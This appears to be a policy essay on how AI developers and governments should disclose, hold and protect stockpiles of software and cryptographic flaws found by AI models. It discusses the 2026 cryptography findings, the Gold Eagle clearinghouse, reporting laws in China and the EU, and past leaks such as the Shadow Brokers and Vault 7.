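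OpenAI gave up much of that leverage by leaving its disclosure timelines open-ended. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that the company expected its models to find more complex bugs, which may take longer to fix. OpenAI can still publish if a vendor seems unlikely to act. Both OpenAI and Anthropic could also write the patch themselves, which the VEP does not provide for. Anthropic already sends a candidate patch with a report where it can.

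### The case for copying it

The VEP would be most useful to a developer in cases the developer's normal rules do not cover. Anthropic will keep to its publication schedule unless it determines there is "a compelling security-related reason otherwise", but its policy does not define "compelling" or name the person who decides. At OpenAI, a program manager keeps records and an engineer checks that each report is accurate, reproducible and well written before it goes out, but this check does not cover whether the report is late. At either company, a finding could go undisclosed for a year without anyone having decided to withhold it.

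Under a version of the VEP, someone would have to justify the delay against written criteria, in front of people who represent those at risk. If the justification failed, the report would go out; otherwise, the board would have to review the case again later, when the facts might have changed. The American government disclosed ten older flaws in fiscal year 2023, which shows that a later review can change the decision.

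None of this depends on the holder being a spy agency. A developer that already discloses nearly every vulnerability on time would lose little by having to explain the exceptions.

### The case against, and what developers have to gain from delay

The objection is that an equities process makes withholding flaws respectable. The process assumes that a flaw's usefulness can justify leaving people exposed, but a developer that does only defensive work has no such use for a flaw. Employees who would now be embarrassed to withhold a dangerous flaw could get a board's permission to do so. An intelligence agency that wanted a flaw left open would know to ask that board.

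The procedure is also slow. A contested case can take weeks to reach the VEP's board, while Anthropic aims to disclose within seven days any flaw that attackers are already exploiting.

Developers can gain from delay or selective disclosure, so this objection is not decisive. Some of their customers run the vulnerable software and would like to hear about a flaw before anyone else. Some are vendors who would like more time to fix their own products than a volunteer project gets. OpenAI's disclosure team checks whether the company itself uses the affected product, which is sensible but gives OpenAI a head start over other users. Developers also have investors to consider. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic in September as trying to persuade Wall Street that they were growing fast and governments that their models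 were not too dangerous. An alarming discovery could help them persuade Wall Street but make it harder to reassure governments.

Public demonstrations of a model's abilities mostly give its developer a reason to disclose what the model finds, and sometimes to disclose too much. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presented new attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use, so publishing them showed what the model could do without putting anyone at risk. With a more dangerous finding, a developer would be tempted to withhold it until the launch of the model that found it.

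Undisclosed flaws also make good test questions, because a model cannot have read about a flaw that nobody has described in public. This gives a developer a reason to keep some findings unpublished and try its next model on them. But the developer can tell the maintainer, wait for the patch and then run the test on an old copy of the software, so it has a reason to delay publishing technical details but little reason to delay the report.

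Relations with government are the most worrying of these interests, because they could lead a developer to keep a flaw open for someone else's use. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*, which also reported that every American intelligence agency was using such models. What the developers find may also hurt these agencies. The cryptographer Matthew Green worried in August that AI could make software too secure and deprive the US government of flaws it relies on to get into suspects' devices, as the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал reported in *ШІ може позбавити спецслужби головного способу зламувати смартфони*. This gives the government, a large customer, a motive to ask developers to delay disclosing flaws, though it is not evidence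 that the government has done so.

Developers do have interests that can conflict with disclosure, such as launch dates and contracts, but they should not weigh them against it. Intelligence value counts in the VEP because the law gives some agencies the job of spying. Nobody has given a developer the job of protecting its launch dates or contracts at the expense of people who own a Norvane router. For a developer, these are conflicts of interest, and a board would exist to keep them out of the decision. The board should copy the VEP's procedure but leave out the balancing of the benefits of using a vulnerability against safety.

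### A board for a developer

The table sketches one way to do this, next to the VEP's arrangements.

| | VEP | Developer's board |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Every flaw that meets the entry rules and has no exception | Only proposals to delay a report, delay publication, or tell a government before the maintainer |
| Members | Ten departments and agencies | The developer's head of disclosure, one of its security researchers, an open-source maintainer, someone who runs an essential service such as a hospital network, and two independent experts |
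| Criteria | Defence, intelligence and operations, commercial relations, foreign relations | Whether disclosing now would harm users more than waiting |
| Default | Disclosure, unless an agency shows an overriding interest | Disclosure on the normal schedule, unless at least three of the four outsiders agree to a delay |
| Appeal | Up through the National Security Council | To an outside inspector who can read the whole file |
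| Later review | Every year | On a date set at the start, when the delay ends unless the board renews it |
| Published counts | Flaws disclosed | Delays proposed, granted and ended; how long they lasted; how often a government heard first; how many of the flaws now have a patch |

The board would have to consider only exceptions, and all other findings would be disclosed under the normal rules without a meeting. Times Leader reports that more than 129,000 verified flaws were found through Project Glasswing between April and July 2026, which is too many for part-time members to discuss one by one. A finding that passed its normal deadline would count as a proposal to delay, so that staff could not avoid the board by doing nothing. The head of disclosure would sign every decision, so that a named person was accountable for each delay.

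A government expert could tell the board which systems a flaw exposed, but would have no vote. The developer's sales, publicity and government-relations staff would have no part in the decision.

Under these rules, if Norvane asked for two more weeks to finish a patch for its router, the developer could simply agree, since Anthropic's policy already allows a 14-day extension. If an intelligence agency asked for two months so that it could keep using the flaw against the ministry, the board would have to refuse, because that use is not among the criteria. If Norvane had gone out of business, the board might reasonably hold back the technical details while internet providers switched off remote management on their customers' routers, but it would have to set a date for publishing those details.

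Outside members would bring a risk of leaks. In late November, when only a limited group had seen some of Anthropic's cryptography papers, Charles Hoskinson said he had received a briefing and posted a scrambled version of one paper's title. Others had unscrambled it by the next morning, according to the blogger thezvi's timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. Knodel observed that even announcing the review group fed the rumours it was supposed to calm. For most software flaws, the board could limit this risk by working from a summary of who is exposed and whether a fix exists, without the proof of concept, but that would not help when the name of the affected technology has to stay secret.

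A board would also last only as long as the company wanted it to. The outside inspector would need a contract that guaranteed access for a fixed term, or a law like the British regulations of 2022.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it closely "on what to disclose and when". They did not name the algorithms, describe their methods or say exactly when they found the weaknesses. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies were moving their systems to those standards by the first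 half of 2027.

The government had already hinted at the findings. On 2 December, according to DT Next's *American tech giants release rare joint statement*, the NSA disclosed that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting cryptography now in use, and it urged operators of national security systems to speed up the same move. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, called the discovery new and "valid" but would not describe it, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*.

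The companies' statement presents the decision to withhold as their own, taken in consultation with the government. It does not name anyone who made the decision or explain what would have happened if the two sides had disagreed. They do seem to have disagreed about whether to continue the cryptography research. The NSA asked both companies to suspend it, according to a New York Times report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies appear to have carried on. The Turkish newspaper Sabah's *NSA’dan OpenAI ve Anthropic’e şifreleme molası talebi* (2026) summarised press reports that the NSA also suggested confining the work to small teams as an alternative. The companies have restricted access to the findings, so they may have accepted something close to that.

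Neither company's disclosure policy clearly applied, because both cover flaws in software and these weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, which has no maintainer to notify. The companies have not published the criteria they used instead, but Anthropic's other cryptographic results suggest that one was whether a result affects systems in use. Anthropic published the July attacks, which affected no system in use. On 30 November it published theoretical papers on the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards, after showing drafts to outside cryptographers and the government. Those results had no practical effect on today's systems either. Anthropic withheld the December findings, which concern algorithms in use.

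If that is the rule, it is the reverse of Anthropic's practice for software, where the most serious flaws have the shortest deadlines. The difference is defensible because a maintainer can often patch a program within weeks, while replacing an encryption algorithm across the internet takes years. Publishing the method would help attackers throughout that time, and defenders can start moving to the new standards without knowing the method.

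Withholding the names of the algorithms is harder to justify, because an organisation with thousands of systems to upgrade needs to know which to do first, and how soon. The two companies are aiming for the first half of 2027, while the NCSC still considers a 2031 target sufficient for the highest-priority services. A hospital cannot tell from the public statements which date better fits its own risk.

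Larger companies know more. Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Cloudflare and Oracle received briefings and asked the government for more detail, according to Sabah. When someone on social media asked Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, what was affected, he replied, "Assume anything that uses RSA or elliptic curve cryptography" (Gongora, *Digital security*). Those are two of the most widely used families of algorithms. On 3 December Google and Mozilla announced that they were moving away from P-256, a common elliptic curve. Attackers could read these clues as easily as hospitals could, so part of the secret was already out while the people with the least expertise still had to guess what was affected.

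The US agencies assessed the danger together with the technology companies involved. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026), the administration says it is also substantially increasing its contact with banks, energy companies and healthcare providers. The administration is promising to inform these organizations, which bear the risk, but this gives them no say in what stays secret.

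Nothing public shows that the VEP or any other equities process considered the findings. The VEP could have, because under the US government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), the process starts when the government learns of a flaw, which can happen through a company's report. But the findings could also have stayed outside the process in several ways. Officials might have decided that a weakness in mathematics is not a flaw in an information system. The exception for partner agreements might apply if the companies handed over the details under a confidentiality agreement. The charter also treats a flaw as publicly known once the vendor knows about it, so briefing Google or Microsoft in enough detail could arguably have removed the case from review even though the public did not know about the flaw.

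The lack of a known process matters because of who received the report. CBS News explains that intelligence agencies in the United States and elsewhere store encrypted data that they cannot yet read, and a weakness in the encryption might let them read it. The NSA's public response has been defensive, since moving systems to the new standards reduces the number that the weakness could open. But the United States has not published a promise like the NCSC's to disclose whatever outsiders report. A developer's board could have asked for that promise before the companies handed over the details. The board could also have published the names of the people who approved the delay, their criteria and the date of the next review without identifying any algorithm.

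## Choosing who holds the stockpile

A board can decide when a flaw becomes public, but somebody has to hold the details until then. Anthropic holds its large store because its models found the flaws, and nobody compared it with other possible custodians first. In July 2026 the US government offered to take on part of the work through a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, so developers now have a choice.

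### The candidates

The possible custodians are the AI developer, the maintainer or vendor, the security firms that check findings, an independent coordinator, a civilian agency, and an intelligence or defence agency. A coordinator passes reports between the people who find flaws and the vendors who must fix them. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The main civilian agency in the United States is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The table applies six tests to each candidate and to an arrangement in which several of them each hold part of the stockpile.

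| Custodian | Power to get flaws fixed | Motive to misuse them | Security record | Legal duty | Reach across borders | Harm if breached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Can write patches and threaten to publish | Launches, customers, government contracts | About a year of holding such a store | Mostly its own promises | Wide, but its home government can put pressure on it | Very high: flaws in many products |
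| Maintainer or vendor alone | Highest, for its own product | May want to hide embarrassing flaws | Uneven; intruders have read bug databases at Microsoft and Mozilla | Light for volunteers, growing for companies that sell in the EU | Serves users everywhere | Limited to its own products |
| Contracted security firm | Low | Could favour its own clients | Varies by firm | Its contract | Varies by contract | Limited to the findings it is checking |
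| Independent coordinator | Moderate: brings many vendors together | Low, apart from pressure from its funder | Long experience, but a growing target | Terms set by its funder | Wide | High if it holds everything |
| Civilian agency | Moderate: can publish, and can order other agencies to patch | Low, but other agencies may want access | Intruders breached CISA systems in 2024 | Public law and its own policies | Weaker; foreign maintainers may distrust it | High |
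| Intelligence or defence agency | Moderate | Strong: it can use the flaws itself | Strict secrecy, but outsiders published stolen NSA tools | Equities process, with exceptions | Weakest | Very high |
| Several holders, each with a part | High if maintainers are among them | Varies, but holders can check one another | As good as the weakest holder | Mixed | Wide | Smaller for each breach |

Somebody besides the maintainer needs a copy of each finding, at least until a patch is out. The maintainer has the most power to fix the flaw, and if it held the only copy, a thief who broke into its files would get flaws in only that maintainer's products. But if Norvane held the only copy of the report about its router and ignored it, nobody else would have the details needed to warn the owners or publish after a deadline. Volunteer maintainers may be willing but overloaded, and 4,458 of Anthropic's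 reports were still unpatched in November.

The AI developer is the obvious second holder. It already has the evidence, and it can run the model again to answer a maintainer's questions or draft a patch. Its weaknesses are its conflicts of interest and its dependence on one government. In June the Trump administration forced Anthropic to take its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos models offline over security worries, then relaxed the order weeks later, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. A company would struggle to refuse a government with that power access to its stockpile of unpatched flaws.

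By November, Anthropic's six review firms had each checked just over 1,000 candidates on average. A firm needs the details only while it is checking a finding and writing the report. It may also have clients who would like early warning, so its contract should require it to delete its copy when the work is done.

A coordinator is most useful when one flaw affects several vendors. Suppose Norvane bought its router's management software from a supplier that also sells it to ten competitors. If Norvane released a patch alone, attackers could study it and break into the other ten companies' routers. A coordinator can tell all eleven companies and get them to release their fixes on the same day.

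An intelligence agency is the hardest custodian to justify. Its staff may be better than anyone at judging a flaw and keeping it secret, but some of them are also employed to break into other people's computers. Foreign maintainers would therefore have good reason not to cooperate. The agency needs warnings about flaws in the systems it protects, but it can receive them without holding the stockpile.

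### How Gold Eagle works

President Trump ordered the clearinghouse on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order puts the Treasury in charge and requires it to consult the National Cyber Director, the director of the NSA and the director of CISA. The clearinghouse is meant to find and validate flaws, decide which to fix first, help distribute patches and stop people scanning the same software twice. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily.

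The White House (2026) announced the launch of Gold Eagle on 14 July and said it was already taking in and ranking flaws. The Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, is also a partner. Cybersecurity Dive reported that much of the work concerns open-source software, whose developers the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, called "important partners".

Suppose three companies scan the software in Norvane's router with different AI models, and each reports the same flaw. Gold Eagle's software checks whether the flaw is real and merges the three reports. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, it then opens a case in the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE) if the merged report meets the requirements for coordinated disclosure, in which the finder and vendor agree privately on when to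 publish. CERT/CC has run VINCE, a web platform, since 2020. In a guide to the platform, CERT/CC described itself as the only coordinator but said other experts could join a case.

The vendor, Norvane, then works on a fix. If it does not respond, CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* allows the agency to publish the flaw as early as 45 days after first trying to contact the company, even without a patch. Nobody in the clearinghouse can order Norvane to write a patch. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes Gold Eagle as mainly a way to coordinate.

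Published accounts differ on which system receives a report first. *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), from the law firm K&L Gates, describes Gold Eagle as a separate platform that sends selected reports on to VINCE, which fits CISA's account. Another law firm, Steptoe, says reports enter VINCE first and then go to Gold Eagle. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* places the clearinghouse inside VINCE. The order affects custody because many reports will never become a disclosure case. If Gold Eagle comes first, the reports it doesn't send on stay on the government's new platform, while in Steptoe's version CERT/CC receives them all from the start.

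Gold Eagle also produces its own findings. A senior official told reporters that the government would use models including Mythos to look for flaws, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. The plan also includes a joint team of government and industry engineers to rank and fix flaws, so company staff may be reading reports about other companies' software.

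### Confidentiality and legal protection

The government has published very little about who may read a report. At the launch, an official told The Record that administrators were still creating a system to distribute the findings without leaks, although the clearinghouse was already receiving them. Two weeks later, K&L Gates found no published guidance on confidentiality, how companies could take part or how the clearinghouse would set priorities. CISA's older disclosure policy lets people who report vulnerabilities ask the agency to withhold their names from vendors, and it protects what vendors say in confidence, but it doesn't list the agencies that may read a report.

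The Software Engineering Institute is a federally funded research and development centre, which works for the government but must stay free of conflicts of interest. It generally cannot compete with private companies, so software vendors have less reason to worry that it will use their secrets commercially. K&L Gates considers this structure well suited to holding sensitive reports. However, the institute's sponsor is the Department of War, and such centres must fully disclose their affairs to their sponsors. That duty probably does not require the institute to hand over every vulnerability file, but no published agreement for Gold Eagle rules this out.

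Information can leave the institute by subpoena, without a leak. In *United States v. Farrell* (2016), a federal judge in Seattle wrote that institute researchers had identified the defendant's internet address while studying Tor, a network that hides its users' identities. The Defense Department had funded the research, and investigators subpoenaed the address. The case did not involve a vulnerability report, but the institute had to comply with the subpoena, so companies should not assume that a university custodian can keep their reports from the government.

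Companies also worry about being sued for what they share. Their main protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which can shield them from liability for sharing threat information with the government. It also exempts the information from freedom-of-information requests, protects companies from antitrust claims and preserves legal privilege. The act lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress then revived it through short extensions, with further lapses between them.

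When Gold Eagle launched, the protections were due to lapse again on 30 September 2026. A stopgap funding bill moved the date to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*), and Trump signed it on 2 September. Congress had not agreed on the next funding measure by 1 December, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*, so the act could lapse within days.

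A longer renewal is possible but uncertain. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the act through 2035, and 35 business associations have asked Congress to keep that provision. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the Senate voted in July against opening debate on its version of the bill, for reasons unrelated to the act. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants any long-term renewal to include a provision on speech. The administration considers renewal essential, and an official said at the launch that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without it.

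Even while the act is in force, a company cannot be sure it covers Gold Eagle. K&L Gates warns that a report sent through a university's platform may not count as sharing with the federal government. The law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (September 2026) advised unsure companies to ask whether contract terms or other government policies could protect them. Individual researchers have less protection. The Justice Department tells prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy does not prevent private lawsuits, and a later administration could change it.

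### Whether the NSA can use reported flaws

The executive order gives the NSA's director a consulting role but has no rule on whether the NSA may read a reported flaw, keep a copy or use it. There is no public evidence that the agency has used Gold Eagle reports for spying, but the existing rules would only partly restrain it from doing so.

CISA treats the reports it collects as exempt from the VEP, so the agencies on the VEP's board cannot vote to withhold a reported flaw from the vendor. That removes the largest danger. But the exemption concerns disclosure, and the NSA could still use a flaw while the vendor was fixing it. If its analysts read the Norvane report on the first day and the patch came out on the sixtieth, they would have two months to break into the foreign ministry's routers, and longer if the ministry was slow to update. The VEP would not stop them, because the vendor would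 already know about the flaw.

Flaws that Gold Eagle itself finds are a separate problem, because CISA's exemption covers its own analysis but other departments are also involved. If War Department staff found the Norvane flaw with Mythos, the government would have a newly discovered flaw that the vendor did not know about. The VEP would then seem to apply in full, including the option to keep the flaw secret. The order calls for fixing what the clearinghouse finds, but by its own terms nobody can enforce it in court.

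The 2015 sharing act sets the strongest limit on use. Agencies may use information they receive under it only for listed purposes, chiefly protecting computer systems, responding to threats of death or serious harm, and prosecuting certain crimes. Ordinary spying on a foreign ministry is not among them. But the act directs Homeland Security to pass what it receives to other departments, including Defense, so it limits the NSA's use of a flaw more than its access to one. Agency lawyers might also argue that breaking into a foreign hacking group's network protects American computers. A report that falls outside the act, perhaps because it went through the university's platform, does not get this protection.

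The administration could settle most of this by publishing a rule that no agency may use a flaw from the clearinghouse for intelligence or attack before users have had time to install a patch. This would go further than the British NCSC's promise to disclose reported flaws, which does not cover their use in the meantime.

### The experts' doubts and the government's answers

A month after Gold Eagle's launch, Cybersecurity Dive asked Katie Moussouris, who runs the disclosure consultancy Luta Security, what she thought of it. She said a clearinghouse would be valuable if it validated reports, merged duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected. But she said CERT/CC did not have the money for enough analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. In March, the security firm Mandiant had found that patches arrived an average of seven days after attackers had working exploits.

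Paul Ruggiero, a spokesman for the institute, told the publication that VINCE would use automation and AI to analyse and rank incoming reports. That should help with sorting, but it does less for the later work, in which someone at CERT/CC has to persuade a vendor that a problem is urgent and negotiate a date. Anthropic's experience suggests the delay would move to this later stage, because Anthropic confirms findings faster than it reports them.

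Moussouris also questioned the choice of the Treasury, which has no history of coordinating disclosures and lacks the trust CERT/CC has built with researchers over decades. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security company Corridor, saw no need for the government to step in. He would rather it rebuilt CISA, which Congress gave this job and which has since lost staff and partnerships. CISA answered part of the criticism by saying that it helps run the clearinghouse, which is meant to supplement private work. Large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, which is a good reason to include the Treasury but a weaker reason to put it in charge.

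The most important objection for custody is that Gold Eagle creates a single valuable target for attackers. Moussouris asked why an attacker would break into more than a thousand software projects and companies when it could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place". Luta Security advises anyone who centralises unpatched flaws to plan for a breach. The officials' promise of a leak-proof way to distribute findings addresses only part of this risk, because an attacker could steal them directly from the database.

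Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, expects most people to keep reporting flaws to maintainers first and to turn to the Gold Eagle clearinghouse when a flaw needs national coordination. If he is right, Gold Eagle will hold few of the world's unpatched flaws, which partly offsets the danger, though those it holds will tend to be the most serious. Its database will also become more attractive to thieves as it persuades more companies to take part.

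Industry groups have started their own projects, including Lightwell from IBM and Red Hat, Akrites from the Linux Foundation and Athena from Chainguard. Athena, which Lorenc runs, is a possible alternative to Gold Eagle, though he said he wanted the projects to work together. In August California announced its own programme to help find flaws in state systems and critical infrastructure. Without an agreed order of reporting, a finder could end up sending the same unpatched flaw to all of them.

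### Duties to report in China and the European Union

Gold Eagle is voluntary, while China requires companies to report flaws to the state. Since September 2021, suppliers of network products have had to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of them, including the affected versions and technical details. The rules also bar people from disclosing an unpublished flaw to organisations abroad other than the product's supplier. Later in 2021, the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business after one of its engineers told the Apache Software Foundation about the Log4j flaw before anyone had told the ministry.

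The rules put a civilian ministry in charge, but *Sleight of Hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), written for the Atlantic Council, found that the ministry shares reports with China's national incident-response centre. The centre's partners included a branch of the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence service. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2022* described an increase in zero-day attacks by China-based groups in the first year of the rules, and judged that the rules were a likely reason.

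Neither source traces a particular flaw from a company's report to an attack, and Chinese groups may have used more zero-days because they had become better at finding them. The sharing arrangement still matters more for custody than the number of attacks does. A finder who thinks only about the ministry's civilian mission will misjudge who can read the report. American companies considering Gold Eagle have a similar reason to ask which departments receive copies.

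The Chinese reporting duty also affects stockpiles held elsewhere. If Anthropic reports a flaw to a vendor covered by the rules, the vendor may have to tell the ministry within two days, long before it has a patch. The same could happen in a VINCE case with many vendors. Withholding the report would leave the vendor's customers exposed, so the finder can only limit the details it sends. According to Bloomberg, Microsoft stopped giving proof-of-concept code to security partners in countries that require such reports in August 2025, and gave them a written description instead. A description is often enough for a partner that writes protections, but it may not be enough for a vendor that has to reproduce the flaw.

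The European Union's duty is narrower. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer must report a flaw in its product once it learns that attackers are exploiting it. It must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix or workaround. According to TechInformed's *Cyber agencies push disclosure beyond the reporting inbox*, this duty has applied since 11 September 2026, and wider rules, including a requirement that manufacturers have a disclosure policy, begin in December 2027.

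The reports go through a shared platform to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team normally passes them to its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold, though it may delay this for security reasons.

In October 2023, while the law was still a draft, dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that governments would gain a constantly updated database of unpatched flaws, which intelligence agencies could use and criminals could steal. They asked lawmakers to ban intelligence and offensive uses of the reports, and to set the reporting deadline at 72 hours after a patch or other protection became public. Lawmakers kept the 24-hour limit but spread the reports across national teams and allowed those teams to delay passing them on.

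The European database should be far smaller than one built on China's rule, because it excludes flaws that nobody is known to have attacked, which make up almost all of an AI developer's backlog. At least one attacker already has each flaw in the European reports, so keeping them secret protects less. The experts' warning still applies, because every flaw in the database is known to have been used against real targets and many will have no patch. If the database were stolen, other criminals could copy the attacks that worked.

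### Giving each holder a part

The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) opposes state clearinghouses and argues for many holders working under shared norms of responsible disclosure. Its main example is Project Glasswing, whose partners did not have to send details of the flaws they found through a government office. Glasswing supports this argument best where a company checks its own code. Cloudflare, for example, can keep the list of flaws in its own software. Deciding who should hold the details of a flaw in an open-source library is harder, because the finder, the maintainer and thousands of companies that use the library may all want them.

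Having several holders helps only if each has a different part of the store. Suppose each holder has a 2% chance of a breach in a given year, independent of the others. With one holder, the chance of losing everything is 2%. If five holders each keep a full copy, the chance that at least one copy gets out is nearly 10%. If each of the five instead keeps a different fifth, the chance of at least one breach is still nearly 10%, and the average loss is the same as with one holder, but a single breach exposes only a fifth of the store.

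In practice, some holders are more secure than others. If splitting the stockpile moved parts of it from a holder with a 2% risk to volunteers with a 6% risk, the average loss from those parts would triple. The developer should therefore send a volunteer project findings only as fast as the project can fix them, and keep the rest. Anthropic already does something close to this when maintainers ask it to slow down.

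A sensible division gives each party only what its job requires:

- **The AI developer** keeps the full record of a finding until users can install a patch, because it may have to answer questions or publish.
- **A review firm** has a finding only while checking it.
- **The maintainer** gets full details of flaws in its own software.
- **An independent coordinator** gets full details when a flaw affects several vendors or when the maintainer does not respond.
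- **A civilian agency** gets the product's name, the severity and advice on protection, and sees the proof of concept only if it is helping to write or test a fix.
- **An intelligence or defence agency** gets the same warning for the systems it protects, with a written ban on using the flaw.

Gold Eagle could fit into this arrangement if it tracked who found each vulnerability and kept most proofs of concept out of its database. It might sometimes need technical details to merge duplicates, since two reports can describe the same flaw in different words. The developers could send a short description first and supply the technical details only when the software found a possible match.

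For the Norvane router, the developer would report the flaw to Norvane, and also to CERT/CC if other brands used the same software. It would tell CISA only that this widely used router had a serious flaw and that owners should turn off remote management. Someone who broke into CISA's database would learn which product to study, which would help a skilled attacker, but they would still have to find the flaw.

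## How vulnerability stores have been stolen or leaked

No confirmed theft of AI-found vulnerabilities had been reported by early December 2026. But thieves and leakers have taken human-found vulnerabilities from stores at spy agencies, makers of hacking tools, software vendors and a bug-reporting platform.

Some of these stores held exploits, meaning finished code that uses a vulnerability to break into a computer. A spy agency tests its exploits until they work reliably, so a thief can use them almost at once. A defender's store mostly holds descriptions and proofs of concept, which usually need more work before an attacker can use them.

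### The NSA and the Shadow Brokers

The NSA lost tools that its hacking unit used to break into foreign targets' firewalls, Windows computers and other systems. The government has never said how many employees and contractors could copy them. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the firewall tools, which exploited flaws in products from Cisco, Fortinet and other companies, and offered to auction the rest. In April 2017 the group gave away the Windows tools, including EternalBlue, which could take over a computer across a network without its user clicking on anything.

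Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers obtained the NSA's tools. Reuters reported in September 2016 that investigators were focusing on a mistake about three years earlier, when an NSA operator left tools on a computer outside the agency and someone else found them. The newest files in the first batch dated from 2013, which is consistent with that timing. Two other people, the contractor Harold Martin and the employee Nghia Pho, went to prison for taking classified material home, but prosecutors never publicly accused either man of supplying the Shadow Brokers.

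If Reuters' sources were right, the NSA knew about the exposed firewall tools for most of those three years, because the operator soon admitted the mistake. It watched for signs that anyone was using the tools but did not tell the companies whose products the tools exploited. The agency did warn Microsoft about the flaw behind EternalBlue after learning of the theft, according to the Washington Post, which reported that the NSA had used the exploit for more than five years. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, a month before the Shadow Brokers published the exploit.

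The patch did not protect organisations that were slow to install it. On 12 May, WannaCry, a program that locked files and demanded payment, began using EternalBlue to spread between computers. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Britain's National Audit Office found that it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 health trusts in England. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

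NotPetya followed on 27 June. It destroyed data, first in Ukraine and then at multinational companies such as the shipping firm Maersk, though it looked like another ransom demand. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion, and Western governments blamed Russian military intelligence. NotPetya also collected passwords and used them to spread to patched computers, so the stolen exploit caused only part of that damage.

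### The CIA's Vault 7

On 7 March 2017 the publisher WikiLeaks announced that it had hacking tools from the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence, and called the collection Vault 7. It contained nearly 9,000 documents and files, according to TechTarget, and covered undisclosed vulnerabilities in Windows, iOS, Android and other common software.

The CIA's internal *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) found that most of the sensitive tools had no internal barriers around them, so people on the development network could see work unrelated to their own jobs. Users shared administrators' passwords, nothing effective stopped them from copying files to portable drives, and old material stayed available indefinitely. The network had nevertheless passed its security certification and met all the agency's requirements at the time.

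The investigators concluded that a CIA employee took the data in spring 2016. Their report does not name the employee, but in July 2022 a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former programmer at the centre, of stealing the files and passing them to WikiLeaks. An earlier jury had failed to agree on the main charges. In February 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison for these and other crimes, including possession of child sexual abuse images.

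The CIA did not learn of the theft until WikiLeaks announced it about a year later. The investigators wrote that if the thief had given the files to a hostile state instead, "we might still be unaware of the loss". They could not determine how much had been taken, and estimated between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The network did not record what each user did, so they had to infer the size of the theft partly from what WikiLeaks published. They judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the folder of finished tools, which was better protected and, at several terabytes, harder to copy.

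The leak mainly harmed the CIA, because foreign governments could now study its methods. WikiLeaks published manuals but only limited source code, so criminals could not readily reuse the tools as they had reused EternalBlue. Vendors still had to work fast. Cisco's engineers went through the documents and found an unpatched flaw in more than 300 models of its network switches. The CIA centre had not prepared a way to limit the damage if its tools became public.

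### Companies that make hacking tools

Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris, builds exploits for the US government and a few allies. Its general manager, Peter Williams, stole eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker. Prosecutors did not name the buyer in court, but CyberScoop reported that details from the plea hearing pointed to Operation Zero. Zetter's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* cites Williams's lawyer as saying that Williams could access all of Trenchant's products and sold only those he thought "least likely to create harm".

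The Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* reports that Williams signed written contracts with the broker, sent the components in encrypted form and took payment in cryptocurrency, with further instalments for technical support. Trenchant lost $35 million, and a judge ordered Williams to forfeit $1.3 million, or about $160,000 per component. A prosecutor put the price at up to $4 million, and the difference probably reflects instalments that the contracts promised but the broker never paid.

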